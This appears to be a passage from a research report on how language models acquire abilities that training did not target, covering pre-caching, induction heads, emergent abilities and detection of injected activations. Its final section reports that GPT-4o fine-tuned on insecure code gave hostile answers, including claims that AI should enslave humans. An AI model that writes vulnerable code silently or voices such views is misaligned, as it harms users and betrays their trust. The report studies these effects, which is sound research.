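To find out whether pre-caching matters for language, Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on short children's stories written by GPT-4. Normal models ended with an average loss of 2.53, and models without pre-caching ended with 3.29. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 13 and 27, so pre-caching makes a large difference to these models. The gap could be partly because myopic training is harder to optimise, since it was clearly less stable in the Othello experiments.

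Probes for parts of speech and for grammatical relations between words did about equally well on normal models and on models trained without pre-caching. In normal models, these features came much more from direct learning than from pre-caching. This makes sense because knowing that a word is an adjective helps to predict the next word. Pre-caching had more influence on a feature that tracked how far through the original story a token came, and in two of the four layers it contributed more to that feature than direct learning did.

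Wu and colleagues had found a much smaller effect when they trained GPT-2, a larger model, on web text. Its loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. They also fine-tuned Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that pre-caching mattered more as models grew. But the gap was large in Rofin and colleagues' tiny models, so the importance of pre-caching must also depend on the data and the training setup.

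Retraining a large model to trace its features would be very expensive. For Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, Rofin and colleagues instead removed one feature at a time from the finished model, using a sparse autoencoder to identify the features. If dⱼ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions of token j with and without a feature at position i, they calculate

Q = (dᵢ₊₂ + dᵢ₊₃ + …) / dᵢ₊₁

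Features with a high Q mainly affect later tokens, and those with a low Q mainly affect the next one. A feature for the article "An" had a Q of 0.011, while one for class and method definitions in computer code had a Q of about 13,700. Features related to code, mathematics and text structure were more common at both extremes. Adding high-Q features to the activations made the model write more code and punctuation.

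Rofin and colleagues show that Q approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence, but only near the finished model and assuming that model predicts its data perfectly. Q leaves out circuit sharing and can't show how a feature arose earlier in training, so it is better evidence of what the features do now than of where they came from.

### Looking ahead

Researchers can often use a language model's current activations to predict words it will produce several tokens later. This is called look-ahead, and pre-caching is one possible explanation for it. Wu and colleagues proposed another, the breadcrumbs hypothesis, in which the features that help most with the next token also happen to be informative about later ones.

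Rofin and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 by training linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the model's activations, then checking which features each map relied on. If pre-caching caused look-ahead, the maps should rely most on features with a high Q. Instead, the correlation between a map's reliance on a feature and that feature's Q was negative at every distance they tried, so the features that best predicted future tokens tended to matter most for the next token. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is certainly evidence that pre-caching and look-ahead are different. But a feature can help with later tokens without identifying any particular one, for instance by recording that a bracket is still open, and these maps could easily miss such a feature.

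A model can look ahead without planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, note that a probe could predict the future output of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, although this counting takes no planning. For a model to count as planning, they require an internal representation of a future word that both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the words leading up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise distinguishes information about the future that a model encodes from information that it uses.

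Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article depends on the noun that follows. The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an" correctly, while the smallest models always chose "a". Features for "accountant" were active before the model produced the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made "an" more likely when a model had wrongly chosen "a".

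In this example, the planned noun is useful for the next token, because the model needs it to choose between "a" and "an". Direct learning alone could therefore build the feature. This may partly explain why look-ahead in Gemma 2 relied so little on pre-cached features.

Planning over longer distances is less common in these models. Earlier research on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku found that when it continued a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" influenced both the rhyme and the words before it. The Qwen-3 models, by contrast, often found a rhyme but seldom planned far ahead for it. How far ahead a model plans also depends on its training task. In its 2025 experiments, *Internal Planning in Language Models* found that models encoded mostly the next few tokens when trained on an artificial grammar, but more distant ones when trained to find paths.

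Training can also fail to build a feature that would help predict the next token. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes models trained to find the route from the centre of a star-shaped network to a given endpoint. The first step is difficult because the model must work out which arm leads to the endpoint. Every later step is easy because, during training, the model is shown the correct route so far and only has to continue along the same arm. Models trained in the standard way failed to learn the first step. Models trained to give the route in reverse succeeded, because every step is easy when starting from the endpoint. Tracing the route back from the endpoint would also have lowered the loss on the original task, but gradient descent didn't find that solution.

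## Abilities found in language models that nobody trained for

Some untargeted properties are visible in what a model can do, unlike the features in the last section, which researchers needed probes to find. One is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which OpenAI reported in its language model GPT-3 in 2020. A year later, Bommasani and colleagues described this ability as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". Rogers quotes this phrase as one definition of "emergent". But an ability that nobody planned or expected can still exist because it lowered the loss.

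### How a model copies a pattern from its prompt

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced much of in-context learning to pairs of attention heads. Suppose a story has already mentioned "Dursleys", which the model reads as the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys", and the text has now reached "D", "urs" for the second time. The pair works as follows:

1. At the first "leys", a head in an early layer copies in information about the token before it. The activations there now record that "urs" came just before.
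2. At the second "urs", a head in a later layer looks for earlier positions whose record matches the current token. It finds the first "leys".
3. The later head copies the token at that position, which raises the probability of "leys" as the next token.

The later head is called an induction head. Its rule works for any tokens, so researchers can identify induction heads by showing a model a random string of tokens twice.

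Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th, where it has more context to use. Early in training, the difference was under 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose to about 0.4, so the model gave the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the change produced a visible bump in the training loss.

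Interventions support a causal link between induction heads and in-context learning. One-layer models can't build the pair of heads, and they never developed much in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single head could also match on the previous token, one-layer models developed in-context learning too. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is mostly correlational. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that induction heads are distinct from "function vector" heads, which carry a compact summary of the task, although the two are correlated.

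Training selected for induction heads, which copy names and phrases from earlier in a text, because ordinary text often repeats these and copying them improves prediction. Induction heads help on average, but they cause some errors as a by-product. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, and models became worse at predicting "Potter" there once they had induction heads.

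### The data that produce in-context learning

Copying a name is very different from learning a new task. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied a task closer to GPT-3's in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Each training sequence showed eight handwritten characters with their labels, then a ninth character whose label the model had to predict. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could memorise the labels in its weights. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, in various people's handwriting, so the model could instead copy its label from the sequence.

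The test for in-context learning used characters that were absent from the training data and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random in each sequence, so memorised labels were useless. When more of their training sequences were bursty, transformers did better on this test but worse at recalling memorised labels. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effects. Seeing each character less often doesn't explain the weaker memorisation, because models trained on 1,600 characters memorised labels much more slowly even when exposures per character were equal.

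Models trained on equally common characters learned either to copy labels or to memorise them, but not both. Chan and colleagues then made the frequency of the r-th most common character proportional to 1/r^α. When α was 1, which is close to the distribution of words in many languages, a single model could copy labels for new characters and remember labels for common ones. In-context learning declined at larger values of α.

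These results support the claim that training selected in-context learning because it helped, since the ability weakened when it was less useful on the training data. But usefulness alone wasn't enough for the models to learn it. With few characters, memorising was easy, and the models did that even though copying would still have worked on every bursty sequence.

### In-context learning that fades

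Chan and colleagues trained their models for 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million steps, using only bursty sequences. Accuracy on new characters rose and then fell, while the training loss kept improving. The models gradually stopped copying, even though copying could have solved every training sequence. Making the models deeper didn't prevent the decline. Adding more characters slowed it, and a penalty on squared weights seemed to stop it.

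Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the effect in a two-layer transformer and found that a hybrid strategy replaced in-context learning. The model used its weights to determine which label belonged to the last character, then looked for that label in the context and copied it, even if it appeared next to a different character. Swapping the two labels in the context distinguishes the strategies, because in-context learning gives the swapped label and the hybrid gives the original one.

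The two strategies share their second-layer heads, but in the first layer, heads that had attended to the previous token switched to attending to their own position. The shared heads help explain why in-context learning appeared at all. When Singh and colleagues reshuffled the labels in every training sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, a new network struggled to learn it. A network learned it quickly if its second layer was copied from one that had already learned the hybrid. In-context learning was therefore easier to learn from data that didn't require it.

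They summarise the competition in a small mathematical model, which can be written as

L = (M₁ + μ)M₂ + αC

where M₁ and M₂ measure how far in-context learning and the hybrid are from complete, and C is the cost of keeping both. (This α is unrelated to the one above.) Perfecting in-context learning makes M₁ zero but leaves a loss of μM₂, whereas perfecting the hybrid makes the whole first term zero. The hybrid has more numbers to learn, so it develops more slowly. In simulations, in-context learning improves first and then disappears as the hybrid takes over.

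If μ is zero, perfecting either strategy is equally good, and the network should permanently keep the one it learns faster. Singh and colleagues tested this by putting an exact copy of the last character's image in the context, which made matching easier. In-context learning then persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer one.

A finished network can therefore lack an ability that training selected for earlier. When in-context learning faded, it still worked on the training sequences, but another strategy lowered the loss further. The loss also never measured performance on new characters, so it did nothing to preserve the more general ability.

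There is less reason to expect this in large language models. Olsson and colleagues found that their measure of in-context learning stayed roughly constant after its early rise. Copying probably stays useful because real text keeps introducing names and facts that a model could not have memorised. But *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an open model with 65 billion parameters, describes questions that the model answered correctly more than half the time at earlier stages of training but less than 10% of the time at the end. These observations are preliminary and concern individual questions, and they don't show that any general ability disappeared.

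### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly with scale

Researchers also found abilities that seemed to be missing from small models and present in large ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters. On Word in Context, a test of recognizing whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one example. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general kind with 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance.

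Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability p^L. The average number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For an answer of ten tokens:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
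|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.006 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The error rate falls steadily, halving from each row to the next, but the score for whole answers starts near zero and then climbs steeply. Small test sets exaggerate the effect. On 100 questions, the model in the first row has about a 55% chance of getting none right. Multiple-choice scoring can also create a jump, because with two options, a model's answer changes from wrong to right when its probability for the correct option rises from 0.49 to 0.51.

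Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on whole answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or multiple choice.

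Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved even at model sizes where accuracy stayed flat. They doubted that a lack of partial credit fully explained the jumps in accuracy, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks. But the multiple-choice example shows how scoring could produce those jumps too.

The metric objection concerns whether an ability such as arithmetic improves gradually or suddenly. Training could have selected for the ability in either case, so the objection doesn't establish its origin.

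### Jumps that remain under smooth metrics

Later experiments found jumps that a change of metric doesn't remove. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers, varying only the random seed. The numbers had up to 35 digits in training and 40 in testing. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successes grew gradually with size, but the most common result changed abruptly, so a researcher who trained one network per size would probably see a jump. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure based on the loss.

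They found a similar split in a 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 language model. They randomised part of its last layers 80 times and trained each version on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some versions learned to answer them and others did not, whereas all versions of a model three times as large scored at or above chance. Much of the difference came from whether a version learned to give its answer in the required format, so this is weaker evidence of a jump in knowledge or reasoning.

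In another of their experiments, networks learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. Two rules gave the right answers in training: moving the main auxiliary verb, which is correct in English, and moving the first auxiliary verb. On test sentences where the two rules give different answers, most six-layer networks followed the correct rule every time, but some always followed the wrong one. The training questions selected for a rule that produced the right answers, and the random seed affected which rule a network learned.

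Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when abilities appear during training. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten random seeds for each size. On a task that required repeating a sequence, the probability of the correct token jumped from one checkpoint to the next. The jump came at different times for different seeds, but earlier on average in larger models. Some of the smaller models never learned the task.

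The researchers then copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the model just after the jump into the model just before it, which recovered most of the improvement. These heads included one that attends to the previous token and one that copies, as in the induction mechanism. They chose the 16 heads with the largest effects on the prompt, so the test shows that new attention patterns can produce the ability but doesn't rule out other changes. In a separate artificial task, pushing a network's attention towards the correct pattern made it learn smoothly and almost at once, which suggests that finding the pattern is the slow part of learning.

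Another proposal is to compare models by pretraining loss instead of size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, a 2025 review, describes a definition by Du and colleagues on which an ability is emergent if only models with lower pretraining loss have it. In the small experiments of *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), models of different sizes acquired certain abilities at about the same loss. But loss is an imperfect guide. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a 7-billion-parameter model that kept improving at mathematics and coding after its pretraining loss had levelled off.

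*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats whether emergent abilities appear suddenly as contested. The evidence best supports the view that many of the reported jumps come from how models are scored, while others are real changes within a training run.

### Whether the training data contained the task

*On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (Nolfi, 2023) explains surprising abilities as indirect results of learning to predict text accurately. For example, a story might describe a chest that contains only a key, which a character then takes. To predict that nobody will take an apple out of the chest afterward, a model needs to keep track of what is inside. Nolfi compares such abilities to those of robots that learned to communicate even though researchers selected them only for their ability to forage. He calls these skills side effects, but in this report's terms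 they are instrumentally selected.

Nolfi also claims that a model's skills always improve when its prediction error falls and worsen when it rises. The fading experiments are a counterexample, since Singh and colleagues saw in-context learning decline as prediction error fell. Nolfi also argues that training on human text should not produce abilities unknown to humans, because the writers' abilities are enough to understand what they wrote. He contrasts this with AlphaZero, which discovered new Go strategies by trial and error. Developers now train chatbots partly by trial and error too, so this argument applies at most to pretraining.

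Rogers objected in 2023 that nobody had shown that a model's abilities went beyond what its training data taught, and the objection also applies here. It is often unclear what would count as showing this. GPT-3's ability to translate French might count as untrained if the data had no parallel texts, or only if the data also had no bilingual word lists, or no French at all. Altering a test question doesn't prove that an ability was untrained, because the data may still contain something similar. Rogers points to tools for searching two public collections of training text.

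Another approach is to design tasks whose correct answers look unlike ordinary text. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described the rules of invented languages to five models or model settings without giving examples of correct output. The rules were chosen to conflict with common patterns in real text. Performance varied a lot, but the models' answers shifted in the direction the rules required, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. The researchers present this as proof that some abstraction occurs, but not as evidence of human-equivalent understanding. The models had probably read many descriptions of grammar, so applying a described rule may not have been a new skill for them, even though the languages were new.

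Chan and colleagues' experiment answers Rogers more directly. The test characters were not in the training data, so the models could do something that no training example had shown. But training may still have selected for the ability. Doing a task well lowers the loss if the corpus contains that task, and even if it doesn't, training may have built the same mechanism because it helps elsewhere, as copying did with the training characters. Searching the data can therefore show whether a model saw examples of a task, but finding none doesn't show that the ability is a by-product.

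### Suddenness, surprise and selection

Whether an ability appears suddenly, whether it surprises anyone, and whether training selected for it are independent questions. Induction heads form abruptly, and in-context learning surprised GPT-3's developers, but training could select for both because copying lowers the loss. GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly when Schaeffer and colleagues scored it by the number of wrong tokens, and arithmetic also helps predict text that contains sums. By contrast, Othello-GPT's internal response to illegal moves could never have lowered its loss, regardless of how quickly it developed.

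Most of the useful abilities in this section are best classed as instrumentally selected, because the abilities that help a model read and write text also help it predict text that people have written. The evidence is strongest for in-context learning, because when researchers changed how much it helped during training, the ability changed too. For most of the abilities that Wei and colleagues list, the case still rests on a plausible explanation of why they would help. Such an explanation is harder to give for a model's ability to detect changes in its own activations, which has little obvious use in predicting ordinary text.

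## How models came to detect changes in their own activations

When a researcher alters a language model's activations during a conversation, the model sometimes reports that something has changed. Developers do not normally reward this ability, and it seems to be of little use for prediction, so it is a good test of whether a language model can have an ability that training did not select for.

### Why training seems to give no reason to look inward

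*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* finds little use for introspection in any of the main stages of training. In pretraining, a model predicts text written by people or sometimes by other models. An accurate picture of people helps with this much more than an accurate picture of itself, because the model's internal workings are probably quite different from the writer's. A model might become so similar to people that introspection would tell it about them, but the essay treats this as speculation. Even then, introspection would help more with predicting dialogue than computer code. A reader commented that the web is full of people describing their own thoughts. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting those descriptions, but this teaches it to imitate introspection rather than to introspect.

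Training on human ratings mainly requires a model to predict what users like. Judging its own uncertainty could also help the model, but according to the essay, this doesn't require a general ability to monitor itself.

Training on problems with checkable answers is the most plausible source of this ability, since a model might write better proofs if it noticed when its reasoning was going wrong. But it can often notice such errors by rereading what it has written, as it would when checking someone else's proof. According to the essay, this kind of training also probably wouldn't create a new ability, because it mostly improves what a model can already do.

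A model might be able to introspect and still not show it. In the training text, "I" almost always refers to someone else, so training on it does little to connect the word with the model's own activations.

These are good reasons to doubt that training selected for introspection, but weaker reasons to think that models lack it, because introspection could be a by-product, and a by-product doesn't need to be useful. In a reply to a comment, the essay's author suggests that human introspection may be "partly a spandrel", meaning a by-product of other traits.

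### Concept injection

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, introduced the main test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a vector for "bread", for example, he recorded a model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. He added the resulting vector v to the activations h in a different conversation:

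h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength of the injection. In that conversation, the prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. The report also had to come before any mention of the concept, so that the model couldn't simply notice what it had just written.

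Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Weak injections often went unnoticed, and very strong ones made the answers incoherent. After one injection of "ocean", the model answered that it noticed nothing but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

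An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. To check this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often. The essay suggests a subtler explanation, that the vector makes the model more likely to talk about bread, and saying yes is the easiest way to bring bread up. Lindsey tried a prompt that invited the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The model still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials, so this explanation probably isn't the main one.

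A model may detect an injection without identifying what was injected. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 4% to 54% of usable trials but named the right concept in at most 14%. When it named a wrong concept, that concept was "apple" about 75% of the time.

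Their controls also showed that a tendency to say yes explains some of the reports. At many layers, an injection made the models about as likely to say that a thought had been injected into *another* model as into themselves. Even at a layer where reports about themselves were clearly more common, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. At such layers, the models still reported injected thoughts more often than they made any of these false claims, so a tendency to say yes doesn't explain all of the reports.

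Normal training never includes an injected vector, so reporting one correctly could not have lowered the loss. Othello-GPT's reaction to illegal moves could not have lowered it either. But the mechanism that detects injections might have been useful for something else, and one way to investigate this is to find out when the mechanism forms.

### Detection appears with preference optimisation

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) compared versions of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The version with only pretraining reported an injection in about 40% of trials with one and 42% of trials without one, so its answers didn't indicate whether an injection had occurred. The finished chatbot detected about 39% of injections at the standard strength, with no false alarms. Post-training had taught the model to say "no" unless its activations had been disturbed,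 rather than just to say "no" more often, which would have lowered both rates.

The developers of OLMo, an open model, released a copy after each stage of training. The copies from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had many false alarms and could not tell trials with a change to their activations from trials without one. That ability first appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares the model's probabilities for preferred and rejected answers with those of a fixed reference copy.

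To find out which part of DPO mattered, Macar and colleagues started from the supervised copy and trained it in different ways on 5,000 pairs of answers. They scored each result by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate:

| Further training | Detection minus false alarms (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the reference copy | +12.8 |
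| A different loss that also compares answers | +14.3 |
| DPO with shuffled pairs | +0.6 |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 |
| Supervised training on preferred answers | −13.5 |
| Supervised training on rejected answers | −16.2 |

A negative score means that the model reported injections more often when there were none than when there was one. Supervised training on the same preferred answers that standard DPO used didn't help, so the comparison with rejected answers matters. The results for shuffled and reversed pairs show that the right answer in each pair must also be marked as preferred. Supervised training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model scored −15.6, so DPO doesn't succeed merely by keeping the model close to its starting point.

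The subject matter of the pairs made less difference. Training on any single domain gave a positive score, from +3.8 to +14.9, and leaving out any one domain still gave at least +8.3. The ability therefore probably did not come from a few special examples, such as conversations about what AI systems can notice in themselves.

These experiments used one model, one injection layer and one injection strength, and even the best score was modest. Macar and colleagues did not determine why comparing answers has this effect.

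### The detection circuit

They did work out much of how the finished Gemma model detects an injection. They used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but describe what an MLP block computes, and found two kinds of feature:

- **Gates**, in later layers, push the model towards answering "No". They are most active when there is no injection.
- **Evidence carriers**, mostly in the layers just after the injection, become more active as the injection gets stronger, and suppress the gates.

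A small example shows why the model needs both. Let δ be the distance that an injection moves the activations along some direction, which can be positive or negative. One carrier responds to positive movements, c₁ = max(0, δ), and another to negative ones, c₂ = max(0, −δ). If both suppress the same gate, its activity is

g = max(0, 1 − c₁ − c₂) = max(0, 1 − |δ|)

The gate is fully active when δ is zero and shuts off when the activations move far enough in either direction. A single linear feature can't respond the same way to both directions, because reversing the movement would reverse its response. To test whether the model could detect movement in opposite directions, Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that it usually detected and injected the difference between their vectors in each direction. The model detected both injections in 23% of pairs.

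The real model has hundreds of thousands of candidate carriers, each contributing a little. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the concept is granite. Others respond to interjections and informal changes of topic in ordinary text.

Interventions support this account. When the researchers injected a concept but set the gates to the values they have without one, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injected runs into normal ones made the model report an injection in up to 25% of trials. Removing the carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. That gate responded to injections much more weakly in the pretrained model, which suggests that post-training developed it.

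Models name the injected concept using largely separate mechanisms in later layers. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models often detect an injection but name the wrong concept. Other habits that models learn in post-training can suppress their reports of injections, so the detection rates may understate how often the circuit detects one.

### Whether this is introspection

The circuit responds to a disturbance, but it may not represent it as a fact about the model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of its activations exceeds a threshold. The program would detect many injections without monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

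Singh and colleagues also tested whether models can tell an injection from an odd prompt. In some trials, they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had both detected ordinary injections with few false alarms, but they often described these trials as injections too. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, the models still couldn't reliably separate the two. The models' reports may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. Singh and colleagues conclude that detecting injections is not enough to establish introspection, though they don't claim that models are incapable of it.

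A commenter on the sceptical essay avoided yes-or-no questions by injecting a concept into one of five sentences and asking the model which sentence it was. The essay's author considered this an improvement on Lindsey's design but found the results suspiciously good for such small models. A tendency to say yes can't explain a correct choice of sentence, but a model could still choose the sentence with the most unusual activations without having any concept of its own states.

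Researchers disagree partly about what "introspection" means. Lindsey requires a report to be accurate, to depend on the internal state it describes, and not to rely on the model reading its own output. The model must also internally represent the state *as* its own, though he acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence of this last requirement. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states through a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, likewise argues that an account of introspection is too permissive if it only requires a system to represent its own states and use them to guide behaviour.

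Training could have produced either a simple disturbance detector or full introspection as a by-product, or selected for it because it helped with other tasks. Deciding whether the ability counts as introspection therefore doesn't show how it arose.

### By-product or useful anomaly detector

The training experiments suggest that detecting injections is a by-product. Training on preference pairs about any subject produced the ability, even though none of the pairs rewarded it, while supervised training on the same preferred answers did not. One possible explanation is that comparing answers teaches a model to reject false claims by default, partly through the gates. Injections would then shut off the gates by activating features that normally count as evidence against saying no.

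The other view is that training built an anomaly detector because noticing oddities is useful. Lindsey suggests such a mechanism as one possible explanation of his results, and the essay calls it plausible that a model would benefit from recognising odd combinations of concepts. Noticing oddities helps somewhat in predicting ordinary text. People online write things that make no sense and then explain that they replied to the wrong comment or that the cat stepped on the keyboard. A model that notices when text stops making sense can better predict the explanation.

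This would also help explain another of Lindsey's experiments. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's answer where it made no sense, and the model later said the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the word, the model tended to accept the word as its own. According to the essay, the model may have been checking the word against its earlier expectations about the text, which the injection had changed. Keeping track of such expectations helps with prediction, so training could easily select for it.

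But this pressure is strongest during pretraining, and the pretrained models could not distinguish trials with injections from those without. They may have registered the disturbance without being able to report it. The most plausible account combines the two views. Many evidence carriers probably formed because they help the model process ordinary text, preference optimisation developed the gates, and the joint response to injected vectors is a by-product of both.

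Researchers could test this by repeating the preference optimisation with a penalty that keeps each gate equally active with and without an injection. The gates could still push the model towards "No" in normal conversation, but they could no longer respond to injections. If the model learned the preferences equally well, the response to injections was not needed and would be a by-product. If it learned them less well, the response was probably useful during training. Researchers would also need to apply a similar penalty to unrelated features for comparison, since any extra constraint might make learning harder.

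Recording the same gates while a model reads Singh and colleagues' misleading prompts would help show whether the circuit detects only injections or oddity in general. If the gates shut off just as they do after an injection, the circuit detects oddity in general. That would weaken the case for calling this detection introspection, but strengthen the case that training selected the circuit, because the training data contains odd text.

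### Predicting and explaining one's own choices

Injected vectors are artificial, so other researchers have tested whether models can detect states that arise normally. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* found little evidence of this in 21 open models. A model's statements about grammar matched its own behaviour somewhat better than they matched another model's, but mainly because similar models behave similarly.

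Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found more evidence of self-knowledge. They asked models to predict, without reasoning aloud, things like a particular word in their next answer or the choice they would make in an ethical dilemma after thinking it through. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021).

A model may not need to look inward to predict its own answers. The sceptical essay points out that someone who is asked "Would you say that Lincoln was the 14th president?" can just consider whether he was. A model can also predict its answer by starting to work it out, and its working will naturally be closer to that answer than another model's would be.

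Naphade and colleagues also showed that self-prediction can come from ordinary fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with randomly assigned words. They then asked the model what its first or second word would be, and let it choose only from the 50 words they had used. Its predictions improved, although it had never seen this question in training and the training had rewarded only its answers.

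Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, followed a similar effect as it developed. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would prefer. Each character valued an option x by

U(x) = p₁x₁ + … + p₅x₅

where x₁ to x₅ are attributes such as noise and price, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the weights p₁ to p₅ are random. The model saw only pairs of options and the correct choice, never the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it how heavily it had weighted each attribute, and compared its reports with weights they inferred from its choices.

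| Training step | Correlation of choices with the true weights | Correlation of reports with choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model therefore learned to make the right choices well before it could describe them. Between the two checkpoints, the learned preferences moved about five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this shift let the model's existing mechanisms for describing things access the preferences. When they trained only roughly the first quarter to half of the layers in a 14-billion-parameter model, its reports became much more accurate than when they trained every layer.

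The researchers also trained 32 pairs of small add-ons for new characters, with one add-on in each pair trained on the earlier checkpoint and the other on the later one. The parts of the add-on that mattered for choosing overlapped more with the parts that mattered for reporting in the later checkpoint (an average similarity of 0.34, against 0.08 in the earlier one). This suggests that accurate reports and choices tend to draw on the same stored preferences.

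The sceptical essay had already proposed this kind of explanation for an earlier version of the experiment. A model predicting Spider-Man's dialogue can use the same description of him to choose his actions and to have him explain his values, without examining its own thoughts. This explanation predicts the shared mechanism, so finding it doesn't prove that the model introspects.

The effect also depends on the model. After the same kind of training, models with 4 and 8 billion parameters chose well, but their reports were *negatively* correlated with their choices. Atkinson and colleagues can't yet explain this, or why the preferences moved to earlier layers in the larger model. The move may have helped the model choose, in which case training selected for it instrumentally. But training never scored the reports, so their accuracy was a by-product.

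## Traits that spread beyond what fine-tuning rewarded

Atkinson and colleagues trained a model only to act on certain preferences, but it also became able to describe them. In other experiments, fine-tuning has changed behaviour that had much less to do with the training task. Models trained to write bad code have praised Nazi ideology, and models trained on lists of numbers have come to prefer owls.

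### Hostile answers from training on insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered only with code that had a security vulnerability, without any comment or warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding requests, as expected. But it also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, including illegal advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

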